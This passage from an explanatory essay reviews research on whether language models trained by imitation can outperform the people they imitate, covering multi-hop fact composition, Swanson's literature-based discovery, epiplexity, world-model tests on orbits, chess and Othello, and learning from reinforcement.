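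In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of them, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. About 20 of the 100 experts give the true answer to any one question, while the other 80 spread their answers over many false ones, so the true answer is usually the most common one. The researchers drew each expert's mistakes independently, so the experiment confirms the theory in a setting where its main assumption holds.

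To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters, which served as fields of expertise, and made each expert more accurate in some clusters than in others. A setting, α, controlled how closely the experts kept to what they knew. An expert who knew a share *s* of a cluster wrote down each fact from it with probability α*s* + (1 − α). At α = 1, experts wrote nothing about clusters they knew nothing about. At α = 0.8, they wrote incorrect versions of a fifth of the facts in those clusters. With enough experts, the model reached near-perfect accuracy even when each expert knew just 10% or 1% of the facts. Its accuracy also rose with α.

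Denoising probably also contributed to the near-perfect scores. The non-experts' mistakes were probably scattered, because the researchers describe the same random substitutions as before, even though they present selection as the remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share. The rise in scores with α is better evidence for selection, because α changes only who writes about what. The researchers tested no α below 0.8, so the results don't cover subjects like astrology.

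### Facts that nobody held together

Suppose one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider heads the government there. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. To find out whether a model could, the researchers gave each expert a single cluster and no false beliefs. They trained a billion-parameter model on 6 million paragraphs of single facts, along with 80,000 two-step facts that some expert could have worked out alone, to teach it the form of the task. They then tested it on about 65,000 two-step questions that required combining facts from different experts.

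The model had learned nearly all the single facts but correctly answered only 34% of the questions that required combining two of them. A shortcut that doesn't combine facts, such as naming the most common entity of the right type, scores 20%. So the model combined some facts, but usually failed to combine two it had learned. Varying the wording of the single facts raised its score to 37%. Adding two-step examples steadily improved the score, but individual experts can supply only a limited number.

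The researchers had a theoretical reason to expect more examples to help. A model can memorise two-step answers, which takes one entry for each training example. Or it can store the single facts and look things up twice, which takes one entry for each fact plus a fixed cost, κ, for the double look-up. A learner that prefers the smaller table will look things up twice as soon as

$$|D| \ge |F| + \kappa$$

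where |*D*| is the number of two-step examples and |*F*| the number of single facts. But in the experiment |*D*| was 80,000 and |*F*| about 54,500, so unless κ exceeded 25,500 entries, the model should have switched to looking things up twice and answered nearly everything. It answered a third. Either double look-ups are very costly for a network of this kind, or its preference for simple solutions is much weaker than the argument assumes.

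When the researchers let the model write down the middle step, here Galadron Abyss, before its answer, its accuracy rose above 60%. They say this turns generalisation back into selection. One expert had written where Glimmerhold died and another had written who governs Galadron Abyss, so at each step the model only has to follow an expert who knew that fact.

This remark matters for the whole dispute because it makes whether the success counts as generalisation depend on whether the model wrote down a place name first, even though the facts, the question and the answer are the same either way. Selection explains the individual steps of reasoning better than it explains their order, even if a supporter of the aggregation view could say that a reasoning model, which may write thousands of steps, performs selection thousands of times. No expert had gone from Glimmerhold to Voidstrider, so the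 model had to find the route itself. The wording of a two-step question reveals the route, but in a long mathematical proof, finding it can be most of the work, even if every step is familiar.

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, explain why writing down the middle step helps. Most texts are about a few closely related things. A Wikipedia page on France names its capital, and a page on Paris describes the climate, but pages on countries seldom describe the climate of the capital. A model asked directly about the climate of France's capital has little to go on, while a model that first writes "Paris" can use both pages. In general, if *A* and *C* rarely appear together but each often appears with *B*, the link can be calculated as

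$$P(C|A) = \sum_B P(C|B)\,P(B|A)$$

Suppose *B* occurs in 80% of cases of *A*, and *C* occurs in 90% of cases with *B* and 20% of cases without it. Then *C* occurs in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of cases of *A*, although nobody has recorded *A* and *C* together. The formula holds only if *A* affects *C* solely through *B*.

Prystawski and colleagues tested this on artificial networks of 100 variables. They chose 25 pairs of related variables, never showed the model both members of a pair together in training, and then asked it to estimate one from the other. Generating intermediate variables improved the estimates, but only when the training data came in small, overlapping clusters of related variables. The researchers point out that the extra steps added no new data from the world.

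Ordinary chatbots may join facts like this all the time. Cunningham notes that GPT-3 answered questions in Catalan fairly well, although only 0.02% of its training text was in Catalan. It could presumably tell Catalan speakers things that none of them knew, by combining facts it learned from other people with the language it learned from Catalan speakers. Cunningham calls this interpolation and argues that it can do the same job as inference. But Cunningham couldn't find a clear example of a question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could.

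### Whether models learn a general way of joining facts

A score of 34% could come from a general method that often fails, or from many separate associations that happen to give the right answer. One way to tell is to ask about people or things that never appeared in a joined fact during training. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, invented 100,000 people with attributes such as a birthday, an employer, a friend and an enemy. They taught models single facts about everyone but two-step facts about only some of them.

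Without writing anything down, the best models correctly answered about three-quarters of new two-step questions about people who had appeared in two-step facts. For everyone else, they got 1% or 2% right, and this held for all nine ways the researchers tried presenting the two-step facts. Even a model that correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about these people did no better. The researchers conclude that the models had probably learned associations tied to particular people rather than a reusable way of joining facts.

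The network's design may be partly responsible. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) also found that a standard model answered almost none of the two-step questions whose middle entity had never appeared in a two-step example. They then built networks that process each question twice and explicitly pass the middle entity from the first pass to the second. Two of the three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When they were trained to predict every word, as language models are, their accuracy rose and then fell.

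Larger models are better at joining separate facts, though the improvement is slow at first. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on a simple two-step question about a person's year of birth. Only the largest standard models reached about 50% accuracy, and they did little better than guessing when 500 tokens of other text came before the question.

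Commercial models have done much better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested them on questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" without letting them write out any reasoning. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly.

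*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, an informal test with 24 prompts, found that Astra can join roughly four or five facts. Its author made up many of the questions. One requires a model to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and recall which element has that atomic number. Astra answered it correctly 20 times out of 20. When the question described Belgrade only as the capital farthest down the Danube, Astra was right 70% of the time.

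These results show that language models aren't inherently unable to join facts, but they don't show how the commercial models do it. Elements, capitals and famous inventors appear together in countless texts, so nobody outside the developers can tell which of them had never appeared in a joined fact. Two studies suggest that familiarity matters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models couldn't join two invented facts but could sometimes join an invented fact to a real one. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. The best models still joined the facts about 80% of the time when the middle entity was a country but only 5% of the time when it was a year, whereas a fully general method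 should work for both.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

People also fail to join facts that are available to them. In the 1980s Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that two groups of medical researchers could publish the two halves of a discovery without reading each other's work. One group shows that *A* affects *B*, the other shows that *B* affects *C*, and nobody asks whether *A* affects *C*. Swanson called these missed connections undiscovered public knowledge.

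The best-known case concerns Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes blood vessels in the fingers and toes go into spasm. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. Fish oil can make blood less viscous, for example, and some Raynaud's patients have abnormally viscous blood. Together, the articles implied that fish oil might help these patients, but no one had proposed it in print. *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) cited a controlled trial with 32 patients, which concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold and delay the spasms.

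Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, listed seven such cases. In one, Swanson had found eleven indirect links between magnesium deficiency and migraine. More than twelve research groups later reported that people with migraine had low magnesium or improved with supplements. Gordon and Lindsay (1996) replicated the fish-oil discovery and developed a search method based on word statistics from MEDLINE, a database of published medical articles.

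Swanson and Smalheiser's program, Arrowsmith, automated much of the search. It took the titles of articles on two subjects, ignored about 5,000 uninformative words and listed the words that appeared in both sets. A person with medical knowledge then judged which shared words pointed to a real connection. This judgement was the hard part, because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of articles. A thousand specialties make 499,500 pairs, and most of those pairs presumably have no useful connection.

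Seven cases chosen by their discoverers can't be used to estimate how often such connections prove correct. A connection can also be misleading. Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect link suggesting that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, could worsen mental symptoms in Alzheimer's patients, but there was already evidence that the drug might protect against the disease. Both links were in the literature, and closer reading couldn't settle which mattered more.

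### Whether all reasoning is extraction

If joining facts counts as extracting information that was already there, a supporter of the aggregation view can claim the fish-oil discovery as a success for aggregation, since Swanson only put together facts from 59 articles. But by that standard every deduction is aggregation too, because the axioms of geometry imply its theorems and the rules of chess imply the best move in every position. No proof, however long or surprising, could count against the view, because its conclusion was always implied by things people had written down. The view would then be compatible with anything a model might do, and we couldn't use it to learn where imitation stops helping.

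One reply is to count only votes and choices among answers that people have already given as aggregation. This makes the view testable, but then even the 34% on two-step questions counts partly against it. It also leaves the problem of written steps, since a model can turn a new question into a series of old ones.

Another reply is that Swanson extracted a hypothesis, not a fact. Medical effects don't always carry over from one link to the next, because *A* may also affect *C* in other ways. Swanson and Smalheiser said they aimed to draw attention to possible connections, not to prove them. The trial supplied the missing information, which reading could not have provided. This reply works for medicine and the other empirical sciences, but not for mathematics, where the conclusion follows from what was already written.

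For mathematics, the better reply is that implied information may be useless to anyone who can't work it out. If 100 known results could apply at each step of an argument, there are 10²⁰ possible arguments of ten steps. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build a theory of information around this point. They start with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess and the training method are short, yet the trained network stores megabytes of information and plays better than any person. Standard information theory, which Claude Shannon founded, has trouble explaining this. If *H* measures the information in data *X*, and *f* is any fixed computation, then

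$$H(f(X)) \le H(X)$$

so computation can never add information. By this standard, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, and a mathematician learns nothing by proving a theorem.

Finzi and colleagues argue that the paradox arises because the standard theory assumes unlimited computing power. Someone with unlimited power would see every consequence of the rules of chess at once. They therefore define information for an observer with a time limit, *T*. Of all the programs that run within the limit, let *P*\* be the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and whatever the program can't predict:

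$$P^* = \arg\min_P \big\{\,|P| + E[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\big\}$$

The length of this program, \|*P*\|, is the epiplexity of the data, the structure that the observer can use. The other term measures what looks random to the observer, and computation can increase both terms.

They demonstrated this with simple rules that repeatedly update a row of zeros and ones. Each digit's new value depends only on that digit and its two neighbours. They applied each rule 48 times to random rows and trained language models to predict the result from the starting row. With one rule, the models quickly learned all there was to learn. With another, they learned nothing because they could not distinguish the output from random digits. With a third, they kept improving with more training. All three rules are equally short, but only the third created much structure that the models could learn.

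*Compositional Objectives* (2026) distinguishes between what is present in data and what can be used. On this account, the fish-oil connection was present in the literature but unusable until someone did the work of finding it. Because people and models have limited time, a deduction can produce a great deal that is new to them even when its premises were already known.

Finzi and colleagues also argue that an imitator can learn more than the producers of its data put in. Their example, borrowed from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, is a murder mystery. The writer can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues. A model that predicts the murderer's name before the detective reveals it has to reason from the clues to the culprit, which the writer never had to do.

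To test the idea, they generated sequences of symbols from random tables of probabilities and gave a model each table with some entries missing. Generating a sequence only requires looking up probabilities in the full table, but predicting it well also requires estimating the missing entries from the sequence so far. The model learned to do this. The experiment is small and artificial, but it shows that training on prediction alone can teach a model a method that wasn't used to generate the data.

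But epiplexity doesn't distinguish a model that has aggregated from one that has generalised, because it measures only how much structure a model takes from its data. A long list of arbitrary facts counts as structure if the facts recur often enough to be worth storing, so a model that had memorised an encyclopaedia could score highly. Finzi and colleagues also caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on new kinds of task.

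The aggregation view can still be tested if its supporters state in advance which ways of combining people's answers count as aggregation. They might include voting, choosing a source and joining facts along routes that people have already taken, but exclude joining facts through a person or thing that had never featured in a join. By that standard, the scores of 1% or 2% that Karmim and colleagues found support the view for small models that answer immediately. Only the developer of a commercial model could run the same test on it, because the test requires keeping chosen facts apart throughout training.

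## The view that the model learns the rules behind the answers

The small models that Karmim and colleagues tested could rarely join two facts about a person unless that person had already featured in a joined fact. A defender of generalisation can reply that the training data were too narrow. On this view, a model that has to predict enough varied material eventually learns how the answers come about, and can then answer questions that nobody in its training population has answered. The argument has four steps:

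1. Predicting what many different people will write or do is harder than writing or doing it oneself.
2. The shortest description of varied data is often the process that generated the data.
3. Training favours short descriptions.
4. So a model trained on enough varied data acquires the rules behind the answers, and those rules also apply where nobody has answered.

### From prediction to rules

Predicting can be harder than producing, as the murder mystery showed. It is harder still with many producers, because a model that predicts the moves of thousands of chess players has to estimate from the record how strong each one is and what each is likely to miss. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compared people with language models at the equivalent task on text from the web. People did worse than even GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B,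 which were already small and old, both in how often their first guess at the next token was right and in how well they spread probability over the possible tokens. Yet people were better than such models at answering questions and writing code, so better prediction doesn't guarantee better answers.

A short description of data can amount to the process that produced it, as a planet's orbit shows. Suppose we record a planet's position 1,000 times and round each of its two coordinates to one of 7,000 values. Each value takes log₂ 7000, or about 12.8, bits, so the whole record takes about 25,500 bits. The law of gravity can reproduce the record from six numbers: two masses, two coordinates for the starting position and two for the starting velocity. At a generous 50 bits each, these take 300 bits. We write down the law itself only once, so the saving grows with every planet we add.

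But we could also describe the orbit briefly without the law of gravity, by giving the size, shape and direction of the planet's ellipse, its period and its starting point. This takes about as many numbers. Both descriptions predict the orbit, but only the law of gravity contains a force.

People's wrong answers may come from a shared misconception, which a model may learn along with the valid rules behind their answers. Learning those rules makes the model better than the people only if the rules still hold on questions they never reached, or if the data also include direct records of the world, such as tables of measurements.

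The claim that training favours short descriptions is the least secure of the four. The loss measures only how well a model predicts, so any pressure towards brevity is indirect and arises because a network is usually far too small to store its data word for word. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was trained on about 37 tokens per parameter. But a network can also save space with rough rules that cover the common cases and ignore the rare ones. The poor results on two-step questions in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* cast doubt on any strong preference for brevity.

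### Questions between and beyond the answers

Cunningham describes two ways in which learning a pattern could let an imitator outperform everyone it imitates. One is interpolation. Suppose one person has surveyed the height of the ground along the western part of a line of latitude, and another has surveyed the eastern part. The first measured 200 metres at kilometre 10, the second measured 400 metres at kilometre 30, and the ground rises steadily in between. If we ask about kilometre 15, each person gives their nearest measurement, and the average is 300 metres. A model that draws a straight line between the two measurements answers 250 metres, which is right. Averaging can't find that answer, because it ignores how far each measurement was from kilometre 15. The model does assume that the ground rises steadily, so it would be wrong if there were a cliff at kilometre 12.

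The other way is a better prior, a better starting assumption about which patterns to expect. Cunningham imagines a language model trained on astronomical records that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. People who expect each observation to resemble the nearest one they know will miss the cycle, while a model that readily fits repeating patterns may find it. The most ambitious hope of this kind is that a model could rediscover relativity from text written before Einstein published it.

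The model's answer would then depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. If someone asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should answer as an astronomer would, because astronomers answer such questions in its training data. If it is given the beginning of an observation log for that date, it should continue with its best prediction of what was observed. The log entry could therefore be more accurate than the answer to the question, and a test made up only of questions would miss what the model had learned. In April 2024, Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had outperformed people because of a better prior.

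### Chess positions removed from the training data

Chess lets researchers choose which kinds of position a model never sees. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network on about 525 million positions from Lichess games. Before training, they removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and the player exchanges it for another piece.

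The correct moves came from Stockfish, not from human players, so the experiment tests generalisation rather than transcendence. There was no crowd of people to average, and the network remained much weaker than the engine it imitated. The network received a full description of each position, which the ChessFormers did not, but no list of legal moves.

| Positions | Legal moves | Moves matching Stockfish's first choice |
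|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions of familiar kinds | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles of familiar kinds | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Ordinary positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Extreme boards with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

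The network almost always chose a legal move, even on boards unlike anything in its data. All four of its illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles involved a pinned piece, one that can't move without exposing its own king to attack. It handled the other 338 puzzles with a pinned piece correctly.

The quality of its moves held up less well. Agreement with Stockfish barely fell on puzzles, which have only one good move, but it fell by almost half on ordinary positions of the removed kinds and almost to zero on the extreme boards. Part of this drop may not matter, because a player with three queens often has many winning moves, and the measure counts any move that differs from Stockfish's as a miss, even if it is only slightly worse. The same applies to starting positions, where several openings are equally good. The network's move in those positions was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the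 time.

Legal moves are also easier to generalise than they look. A knight on a given square can jump to the same few squares however many other knights are on the board. A network that had learned a separate rule for each kind of piece on each square would therefore choose mostly legal moves on the extreme boards, even without a general rule for how knights move. Pins are harder because they depend on how several pieces line up across the board. The results show that the network can recombine what it has learned in positions it has never seen, but they don't show whether it has learned general rules or a large set of local ones.

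### Orbits without gravity

The best-known evidence against the argument concerns planets. For centuries, astronomers predicted orbits without knowing why planets followed them. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that depends on the masses and the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would make the same step from prediction to explanation. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems of up to ten planets and recorded the positions of the planets and the star at regular intervals. A network of 109 million parameters learned to predict each next position. At 32 bits per parameter, the training data written out in full would take about 70 times as much space as the network, so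 the network could not simply have stored the data.

The network accurately predicted orbits in solar systems it had never seen, which is a kind of generalisation. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that the planet had not moved.

To find out what the network had learned, the researchers gave it new tasks with very little data. They reasoned that a student who understands mechanics needs only a few examples to work out a new quantity that depends on mass, position and velocity. They trained 100 copies of the network, each on 100 examples of a different invented quantity of this kind. If the network had organised its data around the physical state of each system, the copies should have given similar answers for systems in similar states. They often gave different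 answers for similar states, and similar answers for very different states.

They then trained the network to output the force on a planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the one that best fitted its predictions. They repeated the search on five random samples of solar systems. Each search returned a different formula, and none was Newton's. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

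Three of the five formulas didn't include distance. As a check, the researchers ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. That search recovered Newton's law every time.

The five formulas are less damning than they first appear, because they all came from the predictions of one retrained network and so don't show that it had stored five laws. When no simple formula fits a set of predictions, the search returns one that fits badly, and a different sample can easily change which one it returns. The formulas do show that the network's predicted forces followed no simple law.

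Asking the network for the force is also a problem because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star. In the simulations, one planet could be 10,000 times heavier than another and follow practically the same orbit, although the force on it would be 10,000 times greater. The network saw only positions, while the comparison method had the masses. Vafa and colleagues reduced this disadvantage by including two examples of the correct force from each test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements do reveal their masses, and again failed to recover Newton's law. In a separate test on our own solar system, they scaled each planet's forces to a maximum of 1 so that its mass no longer mattered, and the predictions were still poor. The conclusion still holds, though the missing masses make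 some of the results look worse than they should.

The researchers also gave a small version of the task to three commercial models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet, with numbers attached to ten of them, and had to predict the rest. The researchers did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The training data for all three models almost certainly included Newton's law many times, so a model that can state a rule may still fail to recognise when it applies.

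### Why prediction may favour ellipses

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins had no more in common than distant ones, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It never fully did, and a network can hardly learn a law about distance without an accurate measure of distance. When Liu and colleagues examined the network, a circular orbit appeared inside it as four blurred clouds.

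They therefore trained new networks on coordinates as ordinary numbers, using simplified data with one planet per system and a star that always exerted the same pull. They varied how many past positions a network could see, then checked how accurately they could read different quantities from its internal activity with a weighted sum. A score of 1 would be perfect:

| Past positions available | Measurements of the ellipse | Force |
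|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With 100 positions, a network can work out the ellipse and continue along it. With only two, it has too little to go on and has to calculate how the planet will accelerate. If the recordings are close together, the next position is roughly

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

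where **r** is the planet's position relative to the star, *M* is the star's mass and Δ*t* is the time between recordings. The last term is the effect of gravity.

The networks that fitted ellipses also made better predictions, because small errors distort a curve less when it is fitted through many points. So training that selects for the best predictions can select against the deeper rule. The force became prominent only after people who already knew Newton's laws had chosen a setting that suited those laws.

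This also makes the original failure less surprising. Vafa and colleagues calculated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time without calculating a force. The paths obey Newton's laws, but the shortest program that generates them may well use ellipses and not forces. A network that had learned exactly how its data was generated could still have failed a test about forces.

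Training on prediction alone may also leave useful structure unlearned. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained some orbit networks to report each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as its next position. These networks forecast orbits better, even though the forecasts did not use the reported value. If training on prediction had already taught the networks everything that helps prediction, the extra training task should have made little difference.

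### A board inside the network

Researchers can also look for a rule inside a model. The most studied case is OthelloGPT, a 25-million-parameter network that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on 20 million games of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Every move in the training games was random but legal, and the network received only lists of these moves, without the board or the rules.

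The model learned to play legally. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), its most probable move is legal in 99.94% of positions. At a temperature of 1, it plays legal moves slightly less often. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that its chance of making an illegal move rises to about 7% near the end of a game.

To test whether the network keeps track of the board, researchers use a probe, a small separate model that predicts the state of each square from the network's internal activity. Simple probes that classified discs as black or white were right about 76% to 79% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead classified discs as "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player to move. Much of that accuracy requires no understanding of the game, because remembering who played where, without ever flipping a disc, also gets many squares right.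 *How High Is 0.6?* used a board without flips as a baseline and reports that the probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

A probe might find information that the network never uses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test for this, in which researchers altered the network's internal activity to change the colour of one disc on its internal board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, not on the real one, so it was using its internal board to choose moves.

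This doesn't explain how the network works out which moves are legal. A person can apply one rule, about trapping a line of discs, in every direction and on every square, but the network seems to rely on many smaller rules. In 2024, Lin and colleagues found a neuron that responded when the latest move was on square A4 and the next two squares in the row were occupied, and that then marked discs in that row as the opponent's. They called this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that short combinations of conditions, such as one square being empty and the next holding an opponent's disc, accurately described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer.

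To check that these neurons mattered, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that could each make a move to the same square legal, and switched off the neurons for one of them. Across 48 non-central squares, this cut the move's probability to less than 1% of its former value in 7.7% of positions with the targeted pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions with the other pattern. So the network has partly separate mechanisms for different patterns that make the same move legal. Since the probability usually didn't fall that far, the network must also have other mechanisms that the researchers didn't find.

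A bag of heuristics can give the same answers as a general rule. The Othello board has a fixed number of squares and directions, so a complete set of local rules would cover every case. The difference would show if some local rules were missing or the board were larger. Both findings can be true of OthelloGPT, which may have a usable representation of the board and apply a collection of separate local rules to it.

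The picture also tends to be only as accurate as the task requires. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to draw the board, the networks often got some discs wrong but drew boards with the same legal moves. Learning to predict moves still helped with new questions. A network that had first learned to predict moves correctly identified the player with more discs 96% of the time, while a network trained on that question from scratch managed 75%.

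### Changing a familiar problem

If a model succeeds by recalling familiar cases, a small change to a problem should make it fail. OthelloGPT learned from random games, which rarely repeat, and another version learned from championship games. Cao and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers replaced a small fraction of the championship version's moves with other legal moves. Most of the games it then produced were invalid. It could also accept a move after one opening and reject the same move after a different opening that led to the same board. The random-move version didn't have this weakness.

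This supports the idea that variety pushes a model towards rules, but it also suggests that ordinary imitation training is less likely to teach them. Human data look more like championship games than random ones. People repeat openings, phrases and methods, and they avoid most of the situations where following a rule would lead to a different answer from following a habit.

Chess960 is a version of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are useless. Mészáros and colleagues entered their network in a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, which calculates its moves afresh and loses little from the shuffle. The network finished third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, where it played people and other programs, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. The researchers suggest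 that human opponents also depend on memorised openings, so the change hurt both sides. The two ratings are not strictly comparable, because they come from different groups of opponents. The contrast is still a reason for caution, because if a fall in performance on altered problems shows that a model relied partly on recall, it shows the same about people.

The network did much worse at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. About 96% of its moves were legal, but it came last in the tournament, with 31 wins in 250 games as White and 76 in 250 as Black. This was not an entirely fair test of understanding, because the network's input describes only the position and could not show that the aim of the game had changed.

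Large language models have shown similar weaknesses. Mészáros and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which Malek and colleagues gave leading models easier versions of reasoning problems they could solve in the original form. The models often failed the easier versions, which suggests that they had learned a procedure for the familiar form and applied it where it no longer fitted. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence of how often current ones fail. The method remains useful because added difficulty can't explain a failure on a simplified problem.

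### When two rules fit the same data

Even perfect prediction may not identify a rule. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give an example with an object circling a fixed centre. Under one law, the pull towards the centre weakens with the square of the distance. Under another, it grows in proportion to distance, as with a spring:

$$a_{\text{gravity}} = \frac{1}{r^2} \qquad\qquad a_{\text{spring}} = r$$

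At a distance of 1, gravity and the spring law both give a pull of 1, so an object that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 follows the same circle under either. No recording of that circle, however long or precise, can show which law is at work. But if we release the object from rest at a distance of 2, the pull is 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring law, so its motion differs from the start.

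Yuan and Liu prove that, under certain conditions, a learner can recover the true law exactly when the available experiments can distinguish every pair of candidate laws. More data of the same kind doesn't help if the candidates agree on all of it. An imitator can't choose its experiments, so it depends on people having recorded a case that distinguishes the right rule from the alternatives. If they didn't, its answer to a new question depends on which rule its design favours.

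Doing well at a task can be an even weaker sign that a system has learned the rules. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied systems that control simple simulated machines, such as a pole balanced on a cart, using an internal model to predict what will happen next. Some performed well even though their internal models became inaccurate within a few steps. When one system worked from images and had to plan with its internal model alone, without the parts trained on reward, its performance fell sharply on two of the three machines. This system learned partly from rewards, not purely by imitation, but the result shows that other parts of a system can make up for a bad model of the world.

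These tests support different conclusions because they rule out different explanations. Accurate forecasts of new orbits rule out simple memorisation, but a network could make them by fitting an ellipse instead of using a law of force. Legal moves on strange chessboards show that at least part of a rule carries over, and editing OthelloGPT's internal representation of the board shows that the network uses what the probe found. Neither result distinguishes a general rule from a sufficiently complete set of local ones. The best evidence for the rule itself would be correct answers in cases where every plausible substitute gives a different answer, including new tasks that depend on the same rule. None of the networks trained only to predict has clearly met that standard. The closest is the orbit network whose input was limited to two positions, and Liu and colleagues only speculate that it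 would work in situations unlike its training data.

Researchers can construct the decisive cases in chess and planetary motion because they already know the rules. For a question nobody has answered, they need a check that doesn't require knowing the rules, such as a later observation or a proof that a computer can verify.

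## The view that the gain comes from feedback, search or other data

Developers can use the results from a proof checker or a later observation to train a model as well as to test it. Most leading systems now learn partly in this way. When one of them outperforms people, it may have learned from its own successes and failures, searched through many possible answers before giving one, or drawn on data from outside the group of people we compare it with.

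### What success and failure can teach

In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt, receives a reward that depends on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned high rewards. Suppose that in some Go position, everyone in the training population plays move A, which wins 45% of the time. Move B would win 60% of the time, but nobody has tried it. A pure imitator will hardly ever play B, and lowering the temperature makes B rarer still. A program that sometimes tries B and records who wins will find out within a few hundred games that B is better. That knowledge comes from the results of the games and was not in anyone's earlier moves. The rules of Go imply that B is better, but in practice somebody has to play the games to find out.

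Go also provides the best-known historical comparison. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. It had learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (David Silver and colleagues, 2017) reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

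The match doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because AlphaGo had also learned from results and AlphaGo Zero had a better network design. So the researchers trained a network of the new design to predict human moves. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within its first day of training. A Go system can therefore far outperform people without any human games to aggregate or generalise from.

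Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think the same will hold much more widely. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong system, and that imitation can't supply theorems or technologies nobody has found. They also think the source of the reward matters. If an expert rates a cake recipe without anyone baking it, the system can't discover a better recipe that the expert fails to appreciate. It could discover that recipe if people ate the cake and reported how it tasted. Silver and Sutton call rewards like these tasting reports grounded, because they depend on consequences.

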